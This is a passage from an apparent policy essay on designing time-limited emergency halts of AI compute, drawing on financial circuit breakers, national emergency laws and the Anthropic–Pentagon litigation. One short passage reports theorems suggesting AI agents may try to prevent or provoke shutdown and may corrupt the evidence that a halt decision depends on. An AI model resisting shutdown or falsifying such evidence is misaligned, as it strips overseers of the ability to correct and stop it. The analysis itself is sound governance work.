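Chipmakers have given conflicting answers about whether tracking is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that tracking was feasible. Foster said they never put this in writing. On 30 November Nvidia announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software,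 which can track processors for government audits.

Nvidia objects much more strongly to remote disabling. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers and would damage trust in American technology. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also objects to location checks, which it expects to create new weaknesses in the chips. The concern is reasonable, because anyone who stole the key to a universal switch could cause a worldwide false halt. It applies less to a switch that one data centre's staff control.

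China has objected too. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chips it sold in China contained backdoors, after American politicians had called for tracking features. Nvidia denied it. China is unlikely to accept chips that a foreign official can turn off, so a worldwide halt would need Chinese hardware controlled by an authority China trusts. The same defence package would also bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If China uses fewer American chips as a result, an American switch could stop less of its computing.

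### Rushing to act before the halt

People who expect a halt may act sooner because of it. Many stock exchanges, for example, use *circuit breakers*, rules that suspend trading when prices fall by a set amount. Some economists argue that investors who fear being unable to sell during a suspension will sell early, pushing prices towards the level that triggers it. They call this the magnet effect.

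China's version lasted four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300 share index suspended trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both limits on the first day. On 7 January it fell 5% within about a quarter of an hour of opening, then reached 7% within a minute or two of trading resuming. The regulator abandoned the rule that night, saying that the magnet effect had made it do more harm than good.

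Investors were also selling because they were worried about a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. But the rule's limits were so close together that anyone who still wanted to sell after the first pause had good reason to hurry.

Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing explain how this can happen in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, investors who have borrowed to buy shares cannot reduce their risk while the market is closed, so they sell when a closure becomes more likely. Their selling makes prices more volatile and a closure more likely still.

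Trading halts went better in the United States in March 2020. Trading stopped for 15 minutes on four days after prices fell 7%, and prices never reached the next limit, at 13%. A working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded that the pauses had calmed the market without causing harm. The industry was judging its own rule, and the central bank's emergency measures that month make the effect of the pauses hard to isolate. Still, the wider gap between the limits probably gave sellers less reason to rush.

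A developer that expects a halt could speed up a training run, release a model early or copy its weights to another country. If a run had 10 hours left when the developer learned that a halt would start in 12, the halt would come too late to prevent the new model. Publishing an exact trigger, such as a third serious incident in a month, would give every developer a similar warning after the second.

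Customers prepare for halts as well. After the June order, the security executive Alex Stamos told The Verge that companies were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States and installing open-weight models. Stamos had helped organize the protest against the order, so he had reason to emphasize its harmful effects. If he is right, the next American order will reach fewer of the systems people use.

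An officer could reduce the rush by freezing releases and transfers of model weights as soon as an alarm arrives, while deciding whether to halt anything else. The full body could also require developers to return a halted run to the last state saved before the alarm. A developer would then gain nothing by speeding up the run, though the rule could not recover weights that had already been released or transferred.

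## Setting the deadline for the full vote

An order to halt AI compute must have a time limit. The full body decides in advance how long a halt can last before the vote, what happens if the ratification deadline passes without a decision, and what it takes to renew the halt afterwards.

A later deadline makes an unwarranted halt more expensive. But if the deadline comes before members can meet, every halt will end before they can vote on it.

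### What happens if nobody decides

Under *lapse by default*, a halt ends at the deadline unless the full body approves it. Under *continue by default*, it stays in force unless the full body votes to end it. If the body has nine members and needs six votes for any decision, any four members can block one. Four opponents can therefore end a halt if it lapses by default, and four supporters can keep it in force if it continues by default.

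When all nine members vote, the default decides the result only if they split five to four. If each member were equally likely to vote either way, that would happen about 49% of the time. Absences make the default more likely to decide the result, because six votes are harder to reach.

| Members voting | Votes for the halt that keep it under either rule | Votes for the halt that end it under either rule | Votes for the halt that leave the default to decide |
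|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 to 9 | 0 to 3 | 4 or 5 |
| 8 | 6 to 8 | 0 to 2 | 3 to 5 |
| 7 | 6 or 7 | 0 or 1 | 2 to 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 to 5 |
| 5 or fewer | None | None | Any number |

Both rules therefore give some members a reason to avoid or delay the vote. If halts lapse by default, a government that wants its company's chips running again can skip the meeting, dispute the agenda or ask for another day to study the evidence, and it never has to vote publicly to restart a dangerous system. If halts continue by default, a government that wants to keep a rival's chips off can use the same tactics.

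If the order lapses by default, a missed halt is more likely, and if it continues by default, a false halt lasts longer. The default also changes the emergency officer's incentives, because an officer who needs six votes by a certain hour has a strong reason to show members the evidence quickly, while one whose order continues without those votes gains nothing by answering questions.

### Seven days in Britain, twelve in France

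The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets British ministers make emergency regulations with the force of an Act of Parliament. Section 27, printed in *Part 2 Emergency powers*, requires a minister to put the regulations before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable. They lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them, so either House can end them by not voting. If Parliament is away for more than five days, section 28 requires its recall within that time. Approved regulations still lapse after 30 days under section 26, but ministers may then make new ones.

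The seven days run from when the minister presents the regulations, so a minister who delays presenting them gets extra time. In the committee debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 25*, an MP was also concerned about the freedom to make new regulations, because a government with a majority could keep winning approval for extensions. The MP wanted ministers to need an ordinary Act after the first period.

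The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review* describes the powers as a last resort, and ministers did not use them even in the COVID-19 pandemic. They relied partly on public health law, which allowed 28 days for approval, not counting long parliamentary breaks. England's first lockdown regulations took effect on 26 March 2020, and the House of Commons approved them 39 days later, on 4 May. A strict deadline has limited value when officials can use another law with a looser one. An AI emergency officer's six-hour limit would have little effect if the same government could issue an export order "until further notice", as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026.

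France gives its government longer. Under Légifrance's *Loi n° 55-385 du 3 avril 1955 relative à l'état d'urgence* (1955), ministers can declare a state of emergency by decree, but only Parliament can extend it beyond twelve days, by passing a law that sets its new length. The extension lapses 15 days after the government resigns or the president dissolves the National Assembly, so a new government or Assembly has to decide again.

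During the 2005 riots in France, a state of emergency began on 9 November and was due to end after twelve days, on 20 November. The Assemblée nationale report (2005) acknowledged that life could hardly return to normal in so short a time. It treated the twelve-day limit as a way to involve Parliament rather than as an estimate of how long an emergency lasts. Parliament then extended the emergency by three months. The government could end it sooner by decree (Sénat, 2005), and did so in early January 2006.

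The emergency declared after the Paris attacks of November 2015 lasted almost two years, until 1 November 2017. Parliament passed the first extension within six days and later passed five more. A later report by the Assemblée nationale listed 3,320 searches, 394 arrests and 560 seized weapons in the first three months. Parliament had to rely largely on what the police and ministers told it to judge whether renewal was needed, and members of a body reviewing an AI halt would depend on the officer's account in the same way.

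French legislators proposed changing both the deadline and the limits on extensions. Tourret (2016), in *Amendement n° CL25*, proposed lengthening the deadline from twelve days to 21 because the government had to prepare a bill and get it through Parliament in that time, but withdrew the proposal. Lagarde, Sage and Zumkeller (2016), in *Amendement n° CL16*, pointed out that the law set no maximum for an extension and suggested six months. The Sénat's comparison of texts shows competing limits of four and three months in a constitutional bill, which President François Hollande abandoned in March 2016. Parliament voted before the first deadline expired each time, but the deadline did little to limit the total length of the emergency.

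### The sixty-day limit on American wars

The US War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. The president must withdraw them within 60 days of when the report was due or submitted, unless Congress authorizes the fighting or extends the deadline. The president can take up to 30 more days if the forces need that time to withdraw safely. The 60-day limit does not apply if an armed attack on the United States has left Congress physically unable to meet.

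On paper, the authority lapses by default, but presidents have read the resolution narrowly. They usually describe their reports as "consistent with" the resolution and avoid citing the clause that starts the 60 days. The 1999 bombing campaign over Kosovo lasted 78 days. Government lawyers argued that Congress had authorized it by funding it, although under the resolution funding alone is not authorization.

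Air strikes on Libya in 2011 passed the 60-day mark in May and continued until October. The Obama administration argued that they did not count as "hostilities" because American forces faced little risk and none were on the ground. The Trump administration made a similar argument in late 2025 about its strikes on boats it said were carrying drugs. *The Priority of Morality* (Cole, 2004) states that courts have consistently declined to hold presidents to the War Powers Resolution.

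The time limit on a compute halt should therefore start at the hour written in the order, whether or not the officer files a report or calls the event an emergency. The limit should also be easier to enforce than one on war. A president who ignores the 60-day limit can keep fighting because he commands the forces, whereas a halted company wants to restart and has the staff to do it. The full body only has to state clearly that operators may restart at the deadline without permission.

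### Stopping the clock under the National Emergencies Act

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 was meant to stop emergencies from staying in force for decades. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* reprints the Act's opening section, which cancelled, after two years, the powers that existing emergencies had given the president. Congress could end any new emergency by a vote of both Houses, and the president could not veto that decision.

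The Supreme Court removed that protection in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case. It ruled that Congress cannot change people's legal rights or duties by its own vote alone, but must pass a bill and send it to the president. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to fit the ruling, so a president can now veto a resolution that ends the president's own emergency. Overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each House. If everyone votes, 34 of 100 senators can keep an emergency in force even if the other 66 and the entire House of Representatives vote to end it.

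Congress voted twice in 2019 to end the emergency that President Donald Trump had declared to build a border wall. He vetoed both resolutions, and Congress did not override either veto. Ending the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023 was easier because President Joe Biden signed the resolution. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which requires no vote. For more than four decades, presidents have renewed the emergency declared in 1979 over the Iran hostage crisis. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* calls this an "exit problem", in which the law carefully sets out how an emergency starts but leaves open the standard for renewing it.

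The Act contains a way to force a vote. Roll Call's *House majority rules when a calendar day isn't what it seems* (2025) explains that a committee has 15 calendar days to report a resolution ending an emergency, and the House must vote three days later. In March 2025, Republican leaders wanted to avoid a vote on the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. The House adopted a rule, quoted in National Taxpayers Union's *The House of Representatives Should Not Change Its Rules*, that the remaining days of its session "shall not constitute a calendar day" for this purpose, so the deadline never arrived.

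Reason's *The House Just Reclaimed Its Tariff Power From Trump* (2026) reports that the House did the same for another set of tariffs in April and repeated the method in September. The House finally voted against the emergency behind the Canada tariffs in February 2026, about a year after Trump declared it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs* reports that six Republicans joined nearly all the Democrats, but it still describes the vote as an example of why Congress struggles to constrain presidents.

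The House also has a standing rule that pauses one of the War Powers Resolution's day counts while members are working in their districts, according to GovInfo. A similar pause would defeat the purpose of a deadline on an AI halt. The founding treaty should count the deadline in hours from a recorded time, include weekends and holidays, and bar the full body from suspending the count by a procedural vote.

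An amendment published by the House Rules Committee in 2020 would have reversed the American default by ending a president's emergency powers after 30 days unless Congress passed a resolution approving them. A majority of either House could therefore have ended an emergency by not voting. The president could not have avoided the deadline simply by declaring the emergency again.

### Requiring a large majority to say no

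A full body can also make approval automatic unless a large majority objects. The International Energy Agency's members adopted this *reverse voting* in 1974, after Arab producers cut oil supplies. Their agreement requires members to reduce consumption and share oil when the group loses at least 7% of its normal supply.

The agency's staff start the process by finding that such a shortage exists or is likely. A committee of members then has 48 hours to meet and another 48 to report on whether the figures are right. The Governing Board then has 48 hours to meet and another 48 to decide. If it does nothing, the finding stands and members must carry out the measures within 15 days. Stopping the measures takes a special majority, which depends on members' oil consumption as well as their number.

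If a nine-member body needed six votes to object, four members could keep a measure in force, as they could under a continue-by-default rule. But here the automatic decision follows a measurement by permanent staff. The danger from an AI system is much harder to measure than oil deliveries, so an automatic order to halt compute would depend more on judgement.

The sharing system's history also gives little reason to favor it. In 1979 Sweden asked for help under the agreement, but the agency did not activate the sharing rules. Members dealt with the Gulf crisis of 1990–91 through a looser plan to release stored oil. Governments still have to carry out an automatic measure, and they may prefer an arrangement they can adapt to the crisis. The agreement remains in force, and Likumi.lv's *Agreement on an International Energy Program* reprints it as amended in February 2022.

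The original Convention on the Law of the Sea (United Nations, 1982) contains an even stronger form of reverse voting. If a technical commission recommended a mining plan and a Council member objected, the plan would still take effect after conciliation unless all Council members, excluding the countries behind the application, agreed to reject it. One friendly country could therefore save the plan. Under the same rule for AI halts, any single rival of the halted company's government could keep the halt in place by refusing to end it.

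### The seabed precedent

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining in international waters and has the closest existing model for a provisional halt. Its rules on exploring for metal-rich nodules require a contractor to report promptly any incident that threatens serious harm to the marine environment. Its Secretary-General must then:

- notify the contractor and the country that sponsors it;
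- report to the technical commission, the 36-member Council and all other members;
- take immediate temporary measures that are "practical and reasonable" to prevent or contain the harm.

The commission examines the evidence and recommends what to do next. The Council may then issue emergency orders, including an order to suspend operations.

The Secretary-General's measures last "for no longer than 90 days, or until the Council decides" what to do. The sensible reading is that they end at whichever comes first, but lawyers for a contractor and for the Secretary-General could disagree about this. A treaty on AI compute could avoid the dispute by adding "whichever is earlier".

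Ninety days is a modest interruption for a mining company with a 15-year exploration contract, but it would cost the AI firm in the earlier example about a quarter of its annual revenue. The Council meets in scheduled sessions, although it can call a special one. An AI body would need members who can meet at short notice, because a deadline set by its normal calendar would be far too long.

Another part of the seabed rules would be easier to apply to AI. Before testing its equipment, a contractor must guarantee that it has the money and technical ability to obey an emergency order promptly. Similarly, an AI developer could show before a large training run that its staff can stop the run and restart it safely. The Secretary-General's power shows that states will accept such an arrangement in a treaty, but it has no well-known record of use, so it is unclear how well it works.

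### Raising the majority for each renewal

In 2004, Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a "supermajoritarian escalator" to make it harder to keep renewing emergency powers after a terrorist attack. The executive could act alone only until the legislature could meet. A simple majority could then authorize emergency powers for about two months. Further two-month periods would need 60% of the vote, then 70%, and 80% from then on.

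Ackerman wanted each extension of an emergency to need a larger majority, so that a growing share of the opposition would have to agree that the emergency was real. He also thought that leaders who expected to need opposition votes later would use their powers more moderately from the start. Under his plan, opposition members would chair the oversight committees and have full access to documents. He preferred rising majorities to a fixed time limit because a real danger may outlast any limit chosen beforehand. Poland has a fixed limit, which allows an emergency of up to 90 days and one extension of up to 60. South Africa already raises the required majority once. Its National Assembly can first extend an emergency by a simple majority of its members, but needs 60% for later extensions.

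The table applies Ackerman's percentages to a nine-member body. It assumes that each member independently has a 90% chance of recognizing that a danger is still real.

| Vote | Share required | Votes needed | Opponents who can end the halt | Chance of failing to continue a justified halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First approval | More than 50% | 5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| First renewal | 60% | 6 | 4 | 0.8% |
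| Second renewal | 70% | 7 | 3 | 5.3% |
| Third and later renewals | 80% | 8 | 2 | 22.5% |

If the four votes were independent, a justified halt would have about a 73% chance of surviving all of them. Members learn from earlier votes, so their mistakes would not be independent, but two determined governments could still end the halt at the third renewal.

David Cole's main objection is that under the 80% rule, 21% of legislators could end an emergency that the other 79% believe is continuing. Ackerman assumed that people overestimate how long danger lasts, but Cole thinks denial can be as irrational as panic. Events in France partly support him. On 14 July 2016 President Hollande announced that the state of emergency would soon end. That night an attacker drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people, and Parliament extended the emergency again.

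Cole also argues that different powers should have different time limits. Keeping investigators inside a developer's offices for six months does far less damage than keeping its chips off for that long, so the full body should not have to renew both by the same majority. He also warns that officials will avoid a strict law if they can use another. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, Congress let the Attorney General detain suspected foreign terrorists subject to new safeguards. More than two years later, the Attorney General had never used that power and had instead detained over 5,000 foreign nationals under older laws.

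Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, doubt that the escalator would produce careful debate. They cite research suggesting that repeated deliberation and supermajority rules can push members towards extremes. They also note that emergencies under Ackerman's proposal could last hundreds of days, and that after a few false alarms the public might dismiss each new declaration as political theatre. The concern about false alarms is stronger for AI halts, because an officer might order one on a 1.5% probability of danger.

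An escalator may not end an emergency even when critics think it should. French deputies approved the December 2016 extension by 288 votes to 32 and the last one, in July 2017, by 137 to 13. Both results pass Ackerman's 80% test if it counts only votes cast. But the Assembly has 577 seats, so only about half its members supported the first and fewer than a quarter supported the second. More deputies would presumably have attended if the result had depended on it. The full body for AI compute should say whether its thresholds refer to all members or only to those present.

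### Pause keys that work once

Some blockchain projects enforce a similar limit in software. Lido is a service that pools people's cryptocurrency and earns rewards for helping to run Ethereum. Its GateSeal mechanism lets a small committee immediately pause certain parts of the system if someone finds a dangerous fault, such as a way to withdraw other people's money. A full vote by the holders of Lido's governance token takes several days.

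When Lido installs a GateSeal, it fixes which parts of the system the committee can pause and for how long. The pause ends automatically, after six days in the first version. The committee can use each GateSeal only once, before an expiry date set at most about a year ahead. Once it has been used or has expired, the token holders have to approve a replacement.

This would have prevented the SEC's serial suspensions of Canadian Javelin. It also means nobody has to decide whether a second order relies on "the same facts", because there can be no second order until the full body restores the power. But someone planning a real attack could first provoke a minor incident to make the committee use up its key. An official with only one key may also save it for something worse and fail to act on the danger at hand. Giving an AI emergency officer two or three keys a year would reduce both problems.

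Automatic expiry is harder to arrange for chips than for Lido. Under Buterin's scheme, the chips would stay off after the halt legally expired unless the signers acted. To solve this, the officer could issue a permission along with the halt that lets the chips restart automatically at the deadline unless the full body cancels it. The chips would need reliable clocks, and anyone who could forge the date could end the halt early.

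### A timetable for a compute halt

The full body could combine these rules in one schedule. Every time in it runs from the hour recorded in the officer's order.

| When | Who decides | What continuing the halt requires | New end of the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Emergency officer | Recorded facts that give reasonable grounds | Hour 6 |
| By hour 6 | Standing committee of five | Three votes and new evidence of a substantial risk | Hour 96 |
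| By hour 72 | Full body of nine | Six votes | Day 18 |
| By hour 96, if too few members came | Full body, second meeting | Two-thirds of those present, with at least five present | Day 18 |
| Every 14 days afterwards | Full body of nine | Seven votes | 14 days later |

The officer gets six hours, which gives investigators the time assumed in the earlier calculation and should also be enough to reach the committee. If each member has a 60% chance of answering in any given hour, the chance that at least three of five answer within four hours is above 99.9%, which leaves two hours to read the evidence and vote. The real chance is lower because people who are asleep or on an aeroplane stay unreachable for hours, so the committee still needs deputies.

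**The full body should hold its first vote within three days of the officer's order.** The order should automatically summon the body, so that no member has to ask for a meeting. Three days would give delegates one day to assemble, one to debate and one to get instructions from their governments. The UN Security Council's meetings on the Congo and Iran suggest that this schedule is possible.

With a single deadline at hour 72, members could end a halt by missing one meeting. Keeping one more day in reserve allows a second meeting and costs the firm an additional $137 million.

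A deadline of fourteen days after approval gives the developer time to repair a fault and outsiders time to test the repair. A halt of that length also costs the firm about $1.9 billion. If the danger would cause a $10 billion loss, members should approve the full fourteen days only if they think the danger is at least 19% likely. Otherwise, they should choose a shorter period.

Renewing the halt requires seven votes. This single step up makes renewals harder without going as far as Ackerman's 80%. At least three governments would have to oppose renewal to end the halt.

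The schedule would make false alarms much cheaper. Suppose investigators clear 90% of the 50 or so false halts in the earlier example within six hours, and the committee keeps the other five in place until hour 96. The false halts would then cost about $4.2 billion in total, less than a tenth of what week-long halts would cost.

### If the vote is blocked

If all nine members attend at hour 72 and only five support the halt, it ends at hour 96 because it needs six votes to continue. The firm can then restart in stages, and the officer cannot halt it again on the same facts. Measures that cause little disruption, such as preserving logs and letting investigators stay, can continue under a separate rule. Governments that voted for the halt can keep chips in their own countries switched off if their laws allow it.

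If the vote fails because members are missing, the number of votes needed at the second meeting depends on how many members attend. Four votes are enough with six members present, and five are enough with seven. An opponent who wants to block the halt therefore has to attend. If fewer than five members come, the halt lapses, since a small group could otherwise impose a long halt on everyone.

An attack on communications may leave members unable to vote even if they want to. The timetable could make an exception when members are physically unable to meet, as the War Powers Resolution does. The committee could extend the halt once, by 48 hours, if all five of its members confirmed that the full body could not meet even by telephone. Without the limit of one extension, the committee could keep the halt going by claiming that the lines were still down.

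The hardest case is a blocked vote when the danger is probably real. If investigators put the chance of danger at 50% and the possible loss is $10 billion, halting for another week would avert an expected loss of $5 billion, about five times what the week would cost the firm. Letting the halt lapse would be a costly mistake, and a government might cause it by blocking the vote to protect its own company.

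Reverse voting could deal with that case. If all five committee members found the danger more likely than not, the halt would continue for one more week unless six members of the full body voted to end it. Four governments could then keep in place a halt that had failed to win six votes. The United States and China might refuse to join a body with this rule, because neither could stop such a halt alone. If they refused, the body would have to let halts lapse by default even when the evidence was strong, and use the four days before the halt ended to warn possible victims and help them disconnect.

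## Preventing misuse and failure to act

A timetable limits how long a bad halt can last, but it can't make an officer honest or willing to act. An officer could order halts to help one company against another. Someone could trick an honest officer with forged logs, and a timid officer could fail to act on any alarm. An auditor could look for signs of each failure, although each sign may have an innocent explanation.

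| Failure | What an auditor would see | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated orders that evade the deadline | A new order hours after the last one expired, with little new evidence | Investigators found another copy of the model |
| Halts that favour a rival firm or state | Similar alarms lead to halts for some developers and not others | Some developers run more dangerous systems |
| Punishment of critics | An order soon after a public quarrel, with reasons written later | The critic's system really was dangerous |
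| Trading on advance knowledge | Large bets against a developer's shares just before an order | Customers had noticed the same fault |
| Planted evidence | Logs from a single source that gains from the halt | The victim of an attack is often the only witness |
| Halts without an order | A company stops "voluntarily" after officials call | The company agreed that there was a danger |
| An officer who never acts | Serious alarms with no order and no recorded refusal | None of the alarms justified a halt |

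Innocent explanations for halting one firm more often than another are hard to rule out when halts are rare. Suppose two firms each have ten similar alarms, and the officer halts one firm six times and the other once. If the officer had picked the seven alarms at random, the first firm would have received at least six halts only about 3% of the time. That would justify an investigation. But with only two halts, both would fall on the first firm by chance about 24% of the time.

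Forged evidence can take weeks to expose. In February 2018 hackers disrupted computer networks at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, using malware that contained false clues pointing to a North Korean group. Security researchers identified the forgery about a month later, and the United States eventually charged Russian military intelligence officers. Someone who planted similar clues in the logs of an AI incident could get a rival's compute halted long before investigators discovered the forgery.

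The forger might also be an AI system. Perez describes theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley in which agents that meet seemingly modest conditions often try to prevent someone from pressing their shutdown button, and in some cases try to get it pressed. Perez also warns that a capable agent can corrupt the evidence that a decision to stop depends on.

Officials can sometimes get a halt without ordering one. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT 5.6 model at the government's request. According to Perez, the company complied under protest, and the government's leverage came only from voluntary agreements. Such a request has no deadline and leaves no order for a court to review.

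### What governments do with emergency powers

The best statistics on misuse come from national states of emergency. The economists Bjørnskov and Voigt report in *State of Emergency* that nine out of ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. Their 2018 paper *Why do governments call a state of emergency?* found that at least 137 countries had a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. Countries without emergency provisions in their constitutions declared emergencies significantly more often than countries with them.

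Bjørnskov and Voigt compare constitutions by scoring six features from 0 to 1. Three describe how easy it is to declare an emergency: who may declare one, who must consent and which events qualify. The other three describe what powers the government gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, or seizing property and censoring the press. Governments that could declare emergencies more easily did so more often after natural disasters, but not after political turmoil. Consent rules therefore seem to have the least effect when a government is most tempted to abuse its powers.

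Governments also break the rules on emergency powers. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations and classified 115 (about 13.5%) as unlawful. Autocracies violated their constitutions more often than democracies did, and emergencies that followed political turmoil were more often unlawful than those that followed natural disasters. In a subset of 97 emergencies declared over domestic events, Bjørnskov and colleagues found a higher risk of unlawfulness during recessions and in countries whose constitutions list more grounds for an emergency.

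There were more unlawful emergencies where a second chamber of parliament had to approve the declaration. A government that expects to lose a vote may skip it. Part of the difference could also come from the longer procedure, which has more steps that a government can get wrong. Requiring a co-signature for AI halts carries a similar risk, since an officer who cannot get one might instead phone the company and ask it to stop.

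The pandemic reversed part of this pattern. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and also more likely in countries with a stronger rule of law and in those with more permissive emergency provisions. One possible reason is that courts and newspapers in such countries expose violations that would stay hidden elsewhere. In *This Time is Different?*, an earlier paper on the first wave, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) found that many governments had used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media, and that many issued executive decrees instead of declaring an emergency.

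Bjørnskov and Voigt also studied whether emergency powers save lives, comparing natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They allowed for the number of people affected, national income and the type of government. More people died where the constitution gave the government greater emergency powers, especially the power to suspend rights. The economists suspect governments use disasters to pursue other aims. But the pattern was much the same whether or not a government had declared an emergency, so something else about these countries may explain the extra deaths.

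None of this research covers a technical regulator. A president who declares an emergency commands soldiers and police, while an emergency officer can only stop specified computing for a few hours, so the 13.5% figure doesn't predict how often an officer would break the law. The studies are more useful for choosing between designs. They give some reason to keep the list of grounds short and the powers narrow, and to stop officials from avoiding the rules by using a different law.

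A halt authority would also produce too few cases for this kind of statistical analysis. Even if 13.5% of an officer's halts were unlawful, there would be a 48% chance that the first five were all lawful. Reviewers would have to examine each halt closely instead of waiting for a pattern.

### When emergency powers become permanent

International bodies resemble a halt authority more closely, because they usually depend on governments to carry out their decisions. In *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen studied six cases at the UN Security Council, the WHO and the European Union. In some cases the exceptional powers became permanent (a "ratchet"), and in others a backlash reversed or limited them (a "rollback").

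During the 2003 SARS outbreak, the World Health Organization (WHO) advised travellers to avoid affected places, including Hong Kong and Toronto, although no treaty gave it the power to do so. Governments broadly judged the response a success, and in 2005 they gave WHO's Director-General formal authority to declare emergencies and issue temporary recommendations.

Margaret Chan, then Director-General, first used that authority in 2009 for H1N1 influenza, and WHO later declared a pandemic. The disease turned out milder than many had feared. The pandemic declaration had activated governments' contracts to buy vaccines, and WHO had kept the names of its expert advisers secret. Critics alleged that drug companies had influenced the decision. An independent review found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticized the secrecy, and WHO now publishes the names.

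The Security Council has also had to accept limits. After September 2001 it greatly expanded a list of people with suspected links to al-Qaeda, whose assets governments had to freeze. The people listed had no hearing. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the European measures against one of them, the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi. The Council created an ombudsperson the following year. Since 2011, any name the ombudsperson recommends removing comes off the list after 60 days unless all members of the sanctions committee agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the Council. By contrast, the EU's temporary rescue fund of 2010 led to a permanent one in 2012.

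Kreuder-Sonnen argues that the outcome depends on whether defenders of a power can persuade others that it was proportionate to the danger. He thinks this explains the outcome better than the institution's formal design or the relative power of its member states. Six cases cannot show how common each outcome is, and persuasion is hard to measure separately from success. But if he is right, an AI officer's first few halts could matter far more than they should, because one lucky halt might win the office lasting new powers and one false halt might end it.

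The full body could reduce the role of luck by voting on the office's powers at fixed intervals, such as every five years, instead of right after a crisis. An officer might become timid as the vote approached, so the officer's own term should end at a different time.

### Judicial review of the Pentagon's action against Anthropic

Courts are the usual protection against an official who uses a safety power to punish someone. In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense tested this protection twice. The department wanted a contract that allowed it to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to permit its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

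The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what followed. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a *supply-chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. He also suggested that he might instead declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide its services. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. The formal letters are dated 3 March. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), no American company had received the designation before.

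The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic resembles a provisional halt because an official cited urgent danger and acted before the company could have a hearing, although the designation didn't stop any chips. The Pentagon had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic presented evidence that contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars could be cancelled.

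The California court ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It also found that officials had acted arbitrarily and had denied the company a hearing without showing that the matter was urgent. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. By the time of the ruling, the government had largely abandoned the memo's main argument, that Anthropic had secret access to its models once the military was using them. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

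Judge Rita Lin compared this argument with what officials had done. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and had kept negotiating a contract with it after the designation. The government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos. Lin accepted that national security decisions deserve deference but wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check" for punishing critics.

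In April, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the parallel designation, refusing to suspend it while the case continued. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war. Yet in the order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court identified Anthropic's refusal as what prompted Hegseth's decision.

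On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the majority considered it the secretary's responsibility to weigh the risks of a new technology. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, the two judges later in the majority had stressed how unpredictable AI models are. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the decision "a spectacular overreach".

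The government's supporters argue that a military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that courts should review national security claims but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker reason to stop contractors from dealing with the company. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, pointed out that the Pentagon had used a rarely invoked security law instead of ordinary procurement procedures.

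On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would grant it. The September ruling stands until the court does so.

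The courts in Anthropic's case moved too slowly to have protected a company from a short halt. Anthropic won a preliminary order in California within three weeks of suing, but waited 171 days for the final judgment there and 200 days for the ruling in Washington. A six-hour halt would have ended before a judge had read the complaint. Courts can still compensate a company afterward and discourage officials from repeating the abuse.

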